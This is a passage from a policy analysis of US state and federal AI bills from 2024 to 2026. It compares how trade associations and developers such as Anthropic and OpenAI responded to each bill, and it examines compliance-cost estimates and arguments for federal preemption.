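An open model would solve part of this problem for the Denver bank, because no supplier could withdraw it or change it overnight. But the bank would have to install its own security fixes and watch for errors, and it would have a weaker claim against the developer if something went wrong. The AI Alliance thinks this is right, because whoever deploys a model controls how people use it. The Health IT End-Users Alliance thinks responsibility should lie mainly with developers, who know how the model works. Each is right about some faults. The bank decides which applicants to score and whether a person reviews the result, but only the developer could have noticed a problem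 in the training data.

Companies that buy AI and companies that build smaller models might find it easier to agree on what information developers should publish. The July signatories praised open models partly because outsiders can examine and test them, so it would be awkward for them to oppose publishing test results. The American Bankers Association asked for a standard model card, which would cost a small developer far less than an outside audit.

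## How each group responded to the same bills, 2024 to 2026

A position on a particular bill commits an organisation to more than a general statement about safety or innovation does. When several groups respond to the same bill, their differences can't come from having different laws in mind.

The table covers ten texts. Dates matter almost as much as positions, because legislators rewrite bills while lobbyists are still sending letters about them. "Opposed unless amended" is a formal category in California's legislature for organisations that will drop their opposition if the bill's author makes certain changes. A dash marks a gap in the public record and doesn't imply neutrality, since companies often comment on drafts in private.

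| Text and outcome | Broad business associations | Technology trade associations | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | U.S. Chamber and CalChamber opposed, 2024 | CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed, 2024 | Asked for amendments, July 2024; cautiously favourable, August 2024 | Opposed, August 2024 | Google and Meta opposed, Musk in favour, summer 2024 |
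| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | CalChamber opposed unless amended, September 2025 | CCIA and TechNet opposed unless amended; BSA and Chamber of Progress opposed, September 2025 | Supported, September 2025 | Asked for changes, August 2025 | Meta welcomed it after signing |
| New York RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | — | — | Had reservations, June 2025; welcomed it, December 2025 | Welcomed it, December 2025 | AI Alliance opposed, June 2025 |
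| Illinois SB 315, enacted 2026 | — | — | — | Praised it, July 2026 | — |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws, struck out July 2025 | U.S. Chamber supported, 2025 | Consumer Technology Association supported, 2025 | Opposed, June 2025 | Asked for preemption generally, March 2025 | Google asked for preemption generally, March 2025 |
| SANDBOX Act, introduced September 2025 | U.S. Chamber listed as a supporter | ITI, NetChoice and TechNet listed | Not listed | Not listed | Meta and Microsoft listed, Google not |
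| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | U.S. Chamber did not comment in testimony, June 2026 | BSA, NetChoice and TechNet welcomed it, June 2026 | — | — | — |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | — | TechNet welcomed it without endorsing it, July 2026 | — | — | — |
| Senate Commerce talks, 2026 | — | BSA asked for narrow rules and preemption, July 2026 | Sceptical, September 2026 | Most supportive, September 2026 | — |
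| Senator Cantwell's framework, autumn 2026 | — | — | — | — | — |

### SB 1047 and SB 53

California offers something close to an experiment, because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote frontier AI bills in consecutive years and many of the same organisations responded to both. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 16 July 2025, *SB 53*, describes the first bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to have a safety protocol and a way to shut a model down before they began training it. Before release, they would have had to assess the risks, put reasonable safeguards in place and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers.

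Wiener softened the bill in August 2024 by replacing a requirement for "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe with a duty to take reasonable care, and by limiting the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for changes like these in July. On 21 August it told Governor Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that such rules should be federal. In its letter asking for a veto, CalChamber still complained that the bill demanded impossible guarantees, a criticism that better fit the version before August.

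Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He then convened an expert working group, whose final report in June 2025 became the basis for SB 53. SB 53 started out less strict than SB 1047, and Wiener loosened it further over the summer.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
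|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Liability | Attorney general could sue over a failure to take reasonable care | No new duty of care | No new duty of care |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | Allowed, if the developer published its reasons | Allowed, if the developer publishes a risk summary |
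| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Developer must disclose whether it could | No specific duty |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | Not required |
| Largest civil penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Oversight | New state board | Attorney general could change who was covered | Department of Technology advises the legislature |

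For a model whose computing power cost $200 million, SB 1047 would have limited the penalty for a first violation to $20 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. However, SB 1047's penalties would have applied only when a violation caused harm or threatened public safety.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, dated 11 September 2025, the late changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Besides dropping the audits, Wiener removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited most reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. He also let developers send the state confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments instead of publishing the assessments. Another change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

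The trade associations' positions changed much less than the bill did. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53 outright. BSA and the Consumer Technology Association also opposed SB 53. CalChamber and its technology partners softened from opposing SB 1047 to opposing SB 53 unless amended. But they already held that position in July, and they kept it in September, after amendments had removed the audit requirement and cut the largest penalty by 90%.

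The joint letter from CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet discusses the text of 5 September in detail, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions since the last amendments, only days earlier. Some of the letter's requests were modest. The three groups wanted 60 days to correct violations, the same period Colorado later allowed. They also wanted more flexibility when a company does not know all the facts within 15 days, no $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and a clear statement that a developer is not responsible for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified.

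They also objected to the bill's design. They thought existing whistleblower law was enough, in line with the U.S. Chamber's general preference for existing law. They also wrote that the law should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, because a smaller company such as China's DeepSeek can build a risky model. The governor's working group had given the same warning. Taken at face value, their argument would have extended SB 53 to smaller firms, an unusual request from associations that often speak for small business. The argument was also convenient for them because the bill covered their largest members.

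The developers moved further. Anthropic went from cautious approval to full support, and was the only frontier developer among SB 53's more than fifty registered supporters. In its letter to legislators, it praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", and said the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many of its rivals already did. Anthropic and those rivals would therefore have had to change little to comply, but the rivals did not register support.

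Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047 but do not appear on the SB 53 register. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed up to a comparable federal or European scheme. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it.

The associations opposed SB 53 even though it lacked SB 1047's liability and shutdown provisions, which suggests that they objected partly to any state law on the subject. The content of the bills seems to have mattered more to the developers, since three that opposed SB 1047 did not register opposition to the milder SB 53.

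Comparing the responses to the two bills is an imperfect test, because more than the text changed between them. Newsom's working group had recommended transparency rules, so a veto was less likely in 2025, and asking for one would have used up goodwill. A developer can also register no position while its trade association objects on its behalf. Google and Meta have long belonged to CCIA, so their silence doesn't prove they had no objections.

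Companies that buy AI are almost absent from the register. No bank, hospital or retail association took a position on SB 53. The closest was the Insights Association, which represents market research firms and opposed the bill unless amended. Their absence is unsurprising because the law places no duties on companies that buy AI, but CalChamber also represents many of them, which may have made separate letters seem unnecessary.

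### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that was stricter than SB 53. The California committee noted that it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than SB 53's 15 days, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The AI Alliance had opposed an early version on behalf of open-source developers. Anthropic took no official position in June, but its co-founder Jack Clark publicly raised concerns about the bill's breadth and its possible effects on smaller companies.

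New York Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the bill before signing it in December. The final law kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the largest penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it but said they still wanted a federal law. As in California, the milder version drew more support from the developers.

Illinois provides some evidence that weaker bills don't fully explain the change in OpenAI's position since 2024. The state's SB 315 added independent verification, which California had considered and then dropped, yet OpenAI praised the law in July 2026 and wanted other states to copy it. Praising a law that has already passed commits a company to little, but OpenAI was also asking more states to impose audits on it.

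### The moratorium on state laws

The two sides switched roles as supporters and opponents when a bill proposed removing rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with any federal safety duty. The U.S. Chamber supported the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quotes the Consumer Technology Association urging senators to preserve it. It also quotes the Club for Growth, a conservative campaign group, saying that states such as California and Colorado should not "regulate AI to death".

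Colorado had already passed a rule on AI use, and California was about to pass one for AI developers. A ban on both kinds of rule gave businesses that use AI and large developers a common cause, which no frontier bill has done.

In June 2025 Dario Amodei argued in the New York Times that the moratorium was too blunt and asked Congress for a transparency standard instead. Google and OpenAI had asked the White House that spring for federal preemption of state AI laws. This put them closer to the associations than to Anthropic, though asking for preemption is not the same as supporting a ban on state laws with nothing to replace them.

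The Senate struck out the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin greatly exaggerates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Commerce Committee chair who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise for a shorter ban collapsed. Supporters soon tried again with the annual defence bill. Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026), a brief by an advocacy group that opposes preemption, reports that the bill text released on 7 December 2025 left out the moratorium after opposition from both parties.

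The brief also explains why there was so much argument over several 2026 proposals to limit preemption to rules on AI "development". The developers' own safety frameworks place most of the important safety work in training, so a company could describe almost any rule about how a model must behave as a rule on development. Demand Progress gives the example of a California bill that would have blocked the deployment of certain harmful systems. The argument is plausible, but its strength would depend on how Congress defined "development" and how courts read the term.

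### The SANDBOX Act's 25 supporters

In September 2025 Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, his bill on temporary relief from federal rules. Its list of supporters is a poor guide to companies' views on safety, even though companies seem to fall into camps on it.

Only six of the 25 names are individual companies: Andreessen Horowitz, Arm, Dell, Meta, Microsoft and Moveworks. Most of the rest are trade associations or free-market groups such as Americans for Tax Reform, though the list also includes Carnegie Mellon University. The supporters' statements vary in strength. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*, Arm says it supports the act, while Microsoft says only that it appreciates Cruz's leadership and looks forward to working with the committee on the bill.

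TechNet thanks Cruz and doesn't mention the bill. The U.S. Chamber praises the idea of regulatory sandboxes, then asks for "a well-designed national framework" that also deals with harmful uses of AI. Meta is warmer and praises a proposal broad enough to help many businesses and "not just a select few". The page also quotes BSA, which is not one of the 25, saying it appreciates Cruz's work to speed up consideration of sandboxes.

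Cruz chairs the committee that handles much of the Senate's technology legislation, so associations have good reason to praise his bill. The act would also do little for companies that mainly train models, because few federal rules apply to training, while many apply to medical devices, lending and the other products that adopters want to build. This may be why Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are not on the list, although it doesn't explain Meta's enthusiasm. Because the bill put no safety duties on frontier developers, a company could support it and still want strict frontier rules.

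### The House proposals

The sponsors of the Great American AI Act released a draft on 4 June 2026 to collect comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The same day, BSA (2026) called it "a credible and substantive effort" and a strong basis for further work.

BSA had opposed SB 53 less than nine months earlier, but it responded more favorably to the federal draft, which was stricter. The draft would have required outside audits of frontier developers, while SB 53 requires no audits. TechNet had shifted in the same direction. The most obvious difference between the two texts is that the federal one would have preempted state laws. These shifts are probably the best evidence in the record that some associations care more about who makes the rules than about how strict they are.

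BSA may have had other reasons to praise the draft. It singled out parts unrelated to frontier duties, including research funding and the revival of a lapsed law on sharing information about cyber threats. It also reserved the right to comment on the thresholds, audits and reporting rules, which would cost large developers the most. Its praise for the draft doesn't commit it to supporting the final bill.

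Other groups and lawmakers were less enthusiastic about the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Representative Ted Lieu, a member of the House Democrats' AI commission, told the Miami Herald that the sponsors had not built the necessary consensus and that the commission would write its own framework by the end of the year. Republican Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation.

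The FRONTIER Act, which followed on 23 July, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, said it was "not perfect" but could pass, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The sponsors' announcement names no company that supports it. That is awkward for the developers who were asking for binding federal rules that summer, because the bill included audits and a power to suspend dangerous models. They may have preferred to wait for the Senate.

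### OpenAI and Anthropic in the Senate talks

In September 2026 the two developers that had asked most clearly for binding rules disagreed over a bill that seemed to have a real chance of passing. Cruz was drafting it with Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that people familiar with the talks thought no other AI safety bill could pass before 2027. Frontier developers and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished text. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* attributed much of the urgency to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction.

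In describing the bill, Senator Klobuchar spoke of guardrails for "the risks posed by AI systems", while Senator Cruz wrote of catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Cruz's description leaves out cyberattacks, which even BSA's narrow wording in July had partly covered. A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters that negotiators were also considering a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

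OpenAI lobbied for a deal in public and in private. Lehane asked Congress to act before it adjourned and to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that by 14 September OpenAI was the most supportive of the developers. Anthropic was sceptical, as were Democrats and AI safety groups, who feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. Amodei's essay on slowing down, which Altman had endorsed, had come out on 12 September.

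OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted a law but disagreed about how good a bill had to be. OpenAI argued that an imperfect law now was better than a good one that might never pass. That would be hard to dispute if the federal law only added to state laws, but the draft would also have overridden state AI laws, as Stan reported. A weak federal law could then have replaced SB 53 and similar state laws with something worse. An imperfect bill was therefore a bigger risk for Anthropic, which wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum standard.

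The talks stalled, and on 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the November election, according to Everett (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement and said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

On 20 October, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that a leaked bill from Anthropic had put the company on the defensive. Around the same time, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* summarised a report by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that the senators had been near agreement on a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic had pushed for developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department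 a continuing power to seek or impose injunctions.

Anthropic did not favor the stricter rule on every point here. It wanted public disclosure, which was stricter than the draft, but it objected to a standing power to stop a developer, which is among the strongest tools a regulator can have. The objection was consistent with its position in June, when it said that governments should be able to block dangerous models but suggested that an agency might have to go to court each time. Anthropic also had recent reasons to distrust the administration, which had been in dispute with it over military use of its models and had restricted foreign access to Mythos. But the objection would have protected Anthropic's business too, and the reports don't show which motive mattered more.

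The story deserves some caution because it rests on unnamed sources, and anyone involved in failed talks has an incentive to blame someone else. Cruz had given a different explanation three weeks earlier, saying the two parties had not agreed.

By then Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had published a frontier AI framework. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a critique of it for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it was a single law that preempted the states. The developers and the main business associations do not seem to have taken clear public positions on Cantwell's plan.

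### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Of the bills in the table, only state ones have become law. SB 53 has been in force since January, the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has enacted SB 315. Every federal proposal has either failed or stalled.

The SANDBOX Act has not become law. The Great American AI Act remained a draft, and its frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Neither committee had acted on it by 9 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan was still revising the bill in November. Bills that have not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

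Bills about particular misuses have gone further. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) recorded in August that the Senate had passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make or spread them. The bill fits the U.S. Chamber's stated general preference for narrow laws aimed at harms that have already happened.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will set the agenda from January. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, and Lieu's commission has promised its framework for a Democratic majority. The associations that hoped to win broad preemption by accepting frontier rules may therefore get a less favourable deal in 2027 than the one that stalled in the Senate.

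## Compliance costs, size thresholds and differing state laws

Groups that disagree about a bill often expect to pay different shares of its cost. A law regulating frontier developers costs a handful of large companies a fairly fixed sum, which they can spread over billions of dollars in sales. A rule on using AI can cost any company a little more for each AI tool it uses, each decision it makes with one and, if state laws differ, each state it operates in. This explains why companies that adopt AI fear use rules more than frontier developers fear developer rules, but not why chambers of commerce have also resisted frontier laws, which exempt nearly all their members.

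### What a frontier law costs a developer

Most of the costs of complying with SB 53 are fixed, meaning that a company pays them however much it sells. They include staff to assess risks, a published framework and reports on new models. Anthropic and OpenAI would add outside audits.

If a full safety programme cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a developer with revenue of $20 billion, 3.3 per cent at one with $600 million, and 40 per cent at one with $50 million, which few companies could survive.

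Legislators use coverage thresholds to avoid that last case. Under SB 53, the $50 million company would have to publish only a basic transparency report. The $600 million company is harder to treat fairly, because it is just over the $500 million line but has the same duties as a company 33 times its size. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by adding duties in steps as revenue and AI spending grow.

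By Anthropic's account, it and many of its rivals already did much of what SB 53 requires, so the law itself costs them less than the whole programme. Anthropic wanted the bill to pass, so it had a reason to understate the cost. If a developer already spends $18 million of the $20 million, the law adds only $2 million, which is 0.33 per cent of revenue for the $600 million company and 0.01 per cent for the largest.

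Compliance costs that small are unlikely to decide whether a frontier developer supports a bill. A power to suspend a model matters much more. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so an order stopping all its sales would cost it more in one day than the safety programme costs in a year.

### What a use rule costs an adopter

Some of an adopter's costs rise in proportion to the number of decisions it makes with AI. Suppose the Denver bank refuses 5,000 loan applications a year with the help of its AI tool. Colorado's law entitles each refused applicant to an explanation, which costs little once software drafts the letters. If one in twenty also asks for a human review, and each review takes an hour of a $60-an-hour employee's time, the reviews cost $15,000 a year.

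Differing state laws can also multiply the costs of each tool. Another hypothetical company uses ten AI tools for decisions such as hiring and credit in 20 states. Every state requires a yearly assessment of each tool but asks somewhat different questions. Assume that a full assessment costs $8,000, that adapting it for another state costs $2,000, and that one thorough enough for the strictest state costs $12,000.

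| How the company complies | Work each year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every state accepts the same assessment | 10 assessments | $80,000 |
| The company meets the strictest state's rules everywhere | 10 longer assessments | $120,000 |
| It adapts each assessment for the other 19 states | 10 assessments and 190 adaptations | $460,000 |
| It starts again in every state | 200 assessments | $1.6 million |

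Even the most expensive method would cost a retailer with $5 billion in revenue only 0.03 per cent of that revenue. Adapting the assessments would cost a company with $20 million in revenue 2.3 per cent, which could be a large part of its profit.

Such a company could instead give up some of its tools, but the Cato Institute (2025) counts the output that companies forgo as part of the cost of AI regulation, along with administration. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2025), a survey of small firms, 29 per cent of respondents said they would use fewer kinds of AI platform if the government required disclosures, risk assessments and human oversight, and 21 per cent said they would be less likely to use AI at all.

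The 20-state example is much worse than anything adopters face today. *AI at Work*, a campaign page from the small-business group Connected Commerce Council, notes that 38 states adopted nearly 100 AI laws in 2025. Many AI laws concern narrow subjects such as deepfakes, which most companies never make. In August 2025, *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) cited a count of only four states with general AI laws. If the example company operated in four states with differing assessment rules, adapting its assessments would bring its yearly cost to $140,000, or $14,000 if it had only one tool.

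How much the differences matter also depends on whether companies can comply everywhere by following the strictest law. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, argued that the most restrictive state laws effectively bind companies operating nationwide. If so, the example company would pay $120,000, only $40,000 more than under identical rules. The complaint would then be that some states are too strict, and an equally strict federal law would cost just as much. States can also set requirements that no single assessment satisfies, such as different forms and deadlines, and then the differences themselves add to the cost.

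Small firms also pay to find out whether a law applies to them. The National Small Business Association's *New Survey* found that only one in ten small businesses has staff who help monitor regulation. It had just over 325 respondents, most with fewer than five employees, so its results are rough. But small firms do face this problem with a law like Colorado's, which has no revenue threshold and depends on whether a tool "materially influences" a decision. They hardly face it with SB 53, because they know they haven't trained a frontier model.

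### Why exempt companies' associations oppose frontier laws

The U.S. Chamber and CalChamber both opposed SB 1047, and CalChamber opposed SB 53 unless amended, although the compliance costs of those bills would have fallen almost entirely on a few large developers. At least four explanations are possible, but they do not fit both bills equally well.

One reason is the fear that a legislature regulating a dozen developers today may regulate software vendors next. SB 53's findings give some grounds for this fear, since they suggest that smaller developers may eventually need rules. The New York City bills that Tomkowitz opposed would have covered ordinary software, allowed private lawsuits and paid bounties to whistleblowers. They came less than a year after the state's RAISE Act, though that doesn't show that the act led to them.

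Wiener narrowed SB 53's coverage before it passed, and Colorado narrowed its use rule. A narrow frontier law can also help business groups resist broader ones, as when Tomkowitz used the RAISE Act to argue against the city's bills.

Another explanation is that small businesses fear higher prices or slower access to new models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (2026) describes owners telling Congress in October that AI must stay accessible. Prices are a weak reason to oppose a frontier law. If the $20 billion developer passed on the whole cost of its $20 million safety programme, a shop spending $3,000 a year on its products would pay $3 more. A shop spending the same amount with the $600 million developer would pay $100 more, but could probably switch to a cheaper supplier.

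Concern about access to models could better explain business associations' opposition to SB 1047, because the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models could have delayed a product that small firms wanted. It doesn't explain opposition to SB 53, which contains no such ban.

Large technology companies may also influence the chambers. CalChamber wrote its letter on SB 53 with CCIA and TechNet, whose members include companies the bill would cover. The U.S. Chamber's 2025 small-business report recommends keeping Section 230, which generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, and opposes antitrust bills aimed at technology companies. Both positions may benefit small firms, but they matter far more to large platforms than to businesses like the family coffee roasters the report profiles.

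The chambers' campaign against state AI laws also has support outside the technology industry. The Meat Institute, the Independent Petroleum Association of America and local chambers in Alabama joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) in a letter supporting the ten-year moratorium. Their signatures are weak evidence of their views on frontier laws in particular, because the moratorium would also have covered rules on AI use that might affect their members.

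The last explanation is that business federations tend to oppose new regulation of any kind. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *A New Bipartisan Push to Defend Free Enterprise* (2026) lists "challenging excessive regulation" among the aims of a wider campaign. The Chamber's *Statement for the Record* criticised a model of government that "picks winners and losers" and predicted that small businesses would be among the hardest hit. Such general arguments can be made against almost any bill, including one that exempts small businesses. The Chamber does support some binding rules, but the largest, the SECURE Data Act, would also replace state privacy laws, some of which are stricter.

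General opposition and the influence of technology members explain the response to SB 53 better than prices or access do. Public letters don't show which of the two matters more, because an association would raise the same objections for either reason. A frontier bill that all the large developers supported would be a better test, because if the chambers still opposed it, those developers' influence would be an unlikely reason.

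### Where the $50 billion comes from

In its 2026 priorities, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also warned that a patchwork of sweeping state laws could cost "over $50 billion in GDP and a quarter million jobs." It gave no source or method for these figures.

The GDP figure closely matches one that Crenshaw and Richards published the previous November. Using REMI, a commercial model that estimates how a change in one industry affects the rest of the economy, they calculated that a 1 per cent fall in national productivity could reduce GDP by $53.7 billion and eliminate up to 713,000 jobs by 2030. They separately estimated that Colorado-style rules nationwide would slow small businesses' AI investment by 0.17 per cent and could eliminate 92,000 jobs. Neither job estimate matches the figure of a quarter of a million.

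They attributed the 1 per cent fall to a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group that supports free enterprise. But Young and colleagues, who wrote the institute's study, took the figure from a James Madison Institute study of Florida and noted that it was only an assumption. The Florida study states, "we assumed that businesses would become 1% less efficient" because of red tape.

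The $50 billion is therefore an estimate of what a 1 per cent loss of productivity would cost, not evidence that state AI laws would cause such a loss. Young and colleagues defended the assumption by comparing it with published estimates that AI will raise productivity growth by between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points. On most of those estimates, a law would have to cancel nearly all of AI's benefits to cause a 1 per cent loss. That is implausible for Colorado's law, which does not regulate most uses of AI.

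The result also depends heavily on the model. The James Madison Institute used a different one and estimated that Florida alone would lose $38 billion a year, or nearly 2 per cent of its output. The Chamber's national figure is about 0.2 per cent of US output. The institute assumed that high earners would lose extra productivity, which may explain part of the difference.

Young and colleagues' own estimates for Colorado vary just as much. In their lowest scenario for AI developers, the 2024 law would reduce the state's GDP by $61 million and its employment by 328 jobs in 2030. They based this on research that found 17 per cent fewer venture capital deals in the EU after its data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. The same research found that the average deal raised about 40 per cent less money. For their highest scenario, they assumed that growth in Colorado's whole technology sector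 would fall by the same proportion, which gives a loss of $5.5 billion in GDP and 30,359 jobs. Smaller funding rounds for start-ups are weak evidence for a GDP loss 90 times that of the lowest scenario.

*Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), a Colorado Sun opinion article that the Colorado Chamber posted on its website, repeats the highest figure, citing a risk of losing $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs "by one estimate."

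For adopters, Young and colleagues assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1 per cent in six industries, including finance and health care, and estimated a loss of about 40,000 jobs in 2030. They also estimated that complying with the rules on hiring and other personnel decisions might directly cost Colorado's employers between $49.7 million and $99.4 million, if it raised their spending on human resources technology by 5 to 10 per cent. This is also a guess, but it is based on something companies actually buy. With the higher figure, the model gives a loss of 1,480 jobs in 2030.

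The study did not estimate what applicants would gain from the law, and it generally left out effects on consumers. It also analysed the 2024 law, which never took effect.

### What the surveys measured

The Chamber often cites a finding that 65 per cent of small businesses worry about differing state laws. The figure comes from an online survey of 3,870 firms with fewer than 250 employees, which Teneo Research ran in June 2025. Teneo asked whether they agreed, strongly or somewhat, that complying with different laws "on privacy, AI, and technology" in states where they are not headquartered would expose them to higher compliance and litigation costs.

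This is reasonable evidence that many owners are uneasy, but not evidence of cost, because they were not asked what they had spent or whether any such law applied to them. Agree-or-disagree questions also tend to produce more agreement than neutral ones. The question combined three subjects, so the answers don't show how many respondents were thinking of AI. Crenshaw and Richards presented the 65 per cent as concern about conflicting AI laws, while the survey report used the same answers to argue for a national privacy law.

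The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) reports that six in ten small firms worried about state laws and that 66 per cent used AI, up from 58 per cent in the previous edition. Worry about state laws does not seem to have stopped small firms from adopting AI, though some might have adopted more without it.

The Chamber stretched another survey result further. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *defining the future of business* cites a Chamber report as "proving" that patchwork regulation would hurt 77 per cent of small businesses using AI. But the 2025 survey asked those firms about limits on their access to AI or their use of it. Some rules don't limit access, such as a requirement that companies tell job applicants about an AI tool.

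### Estimates for comparable laws

Cost estimates for privacy laws are a better guide to the cost of rules on AI use, because privacy laws also reach many ordinary businesses. In 2019, Berkeley Economic Advising and Research prepared an official assessment of California's Consumer Privacy Act for the state's justice department. It estimated the initial cost of compliance at about $55 billion, with an average of $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. At those averages, a firm of ten would pay $5,000 per employee and a firm of 10,000 would pay $200. The assessment also relied on assumptions, but they were about the work firms would have to do. Its estimates support the Chamber's point that small firms pay more for their size.

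The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's own general estimate of this effect is much smaller. Its *Letter for the Record on Senate Small Business Committee Hearing*, citing work from 2017, put the regulatory burden per employee roughly 20 per cent higher for small businesses than for larger ones.

Crenshaw and Richards cited a cost of nearly $16,000 a year for a small business in California under the state's newer rules on automated decisions, privacy and cybersecurity. They argued that firms elsewhere would have to absorb such costs to sell nationwide, and that a coffee shop owner would hesitate to use AI to expand. But California's privacy law generally exempts businesses with less than about $26 million in yearly revenue unless they trade in personal data on a large scale, so a coffee shop would almost certainly pay nothing.

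The GDPR research that Young and colleagues cited is stronger evidence than any of these forecasts because it measured what happened after a law took effect. One study found the fall in venture capital, and another found that some app developers left the market and half as many new apps entered it. The research shows that strict data rules can be expensive, but it provides very little evidence on whether differing rules are, because the GDPR is a single law for the whole EU.

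Official figures on Colorado's law mostly concern government. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) covers the 2024 law's effects on state and local budgets. The James Madison Institute put the cost to taxpayers of implementing that law at $5 million a year, more than 100 times what the legislature set aside for the first year of the narrower replacement. Neither figure includes what businesses spend.

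Supporters of preemption give very different estimates of its value. CCIA's estimate rests mostly on $561 billion in extra federal tax revenue through 2035. Federal taxes take about 17 per cent of GDP, so GDP would have to be roughly $330 billion higher in an average year to produce that much. This is about six times the loss that Crenshaw and Richards attributed to an assumed fall in productivity.

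### The case for one national rule

A single rule saves money when companies would otherwise repeat the same work. In the 20-state example, it would save the company $380,000 a year compared with adapting every assessment. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), the coalition letter that CCIA signed in January, argues that companies pass these costs on in higher prices, and that large firms can absorb them while start-ups cannot. The argument is sound for rules on AI use and is the Chamber's best economic argument.

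But a single federal rule can also save companies money by requiring less than state laws do, partly at the expense of the people those laws protect. TechInformed reported on objections to the SECURE Data Act, a federal privacy bill, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. Twelve states make companies honour a browser or device setting that opts a person out of targeted advertising and data sales everywhere at once. The bill would not require this, and would instead give the commerce secretary three years to study whether it was feasible. Companies would save the cost of recognising the setting, but people would have to opt out company by company. California's privacy agency also opposes the bill and wants a federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling," so that states could require more.

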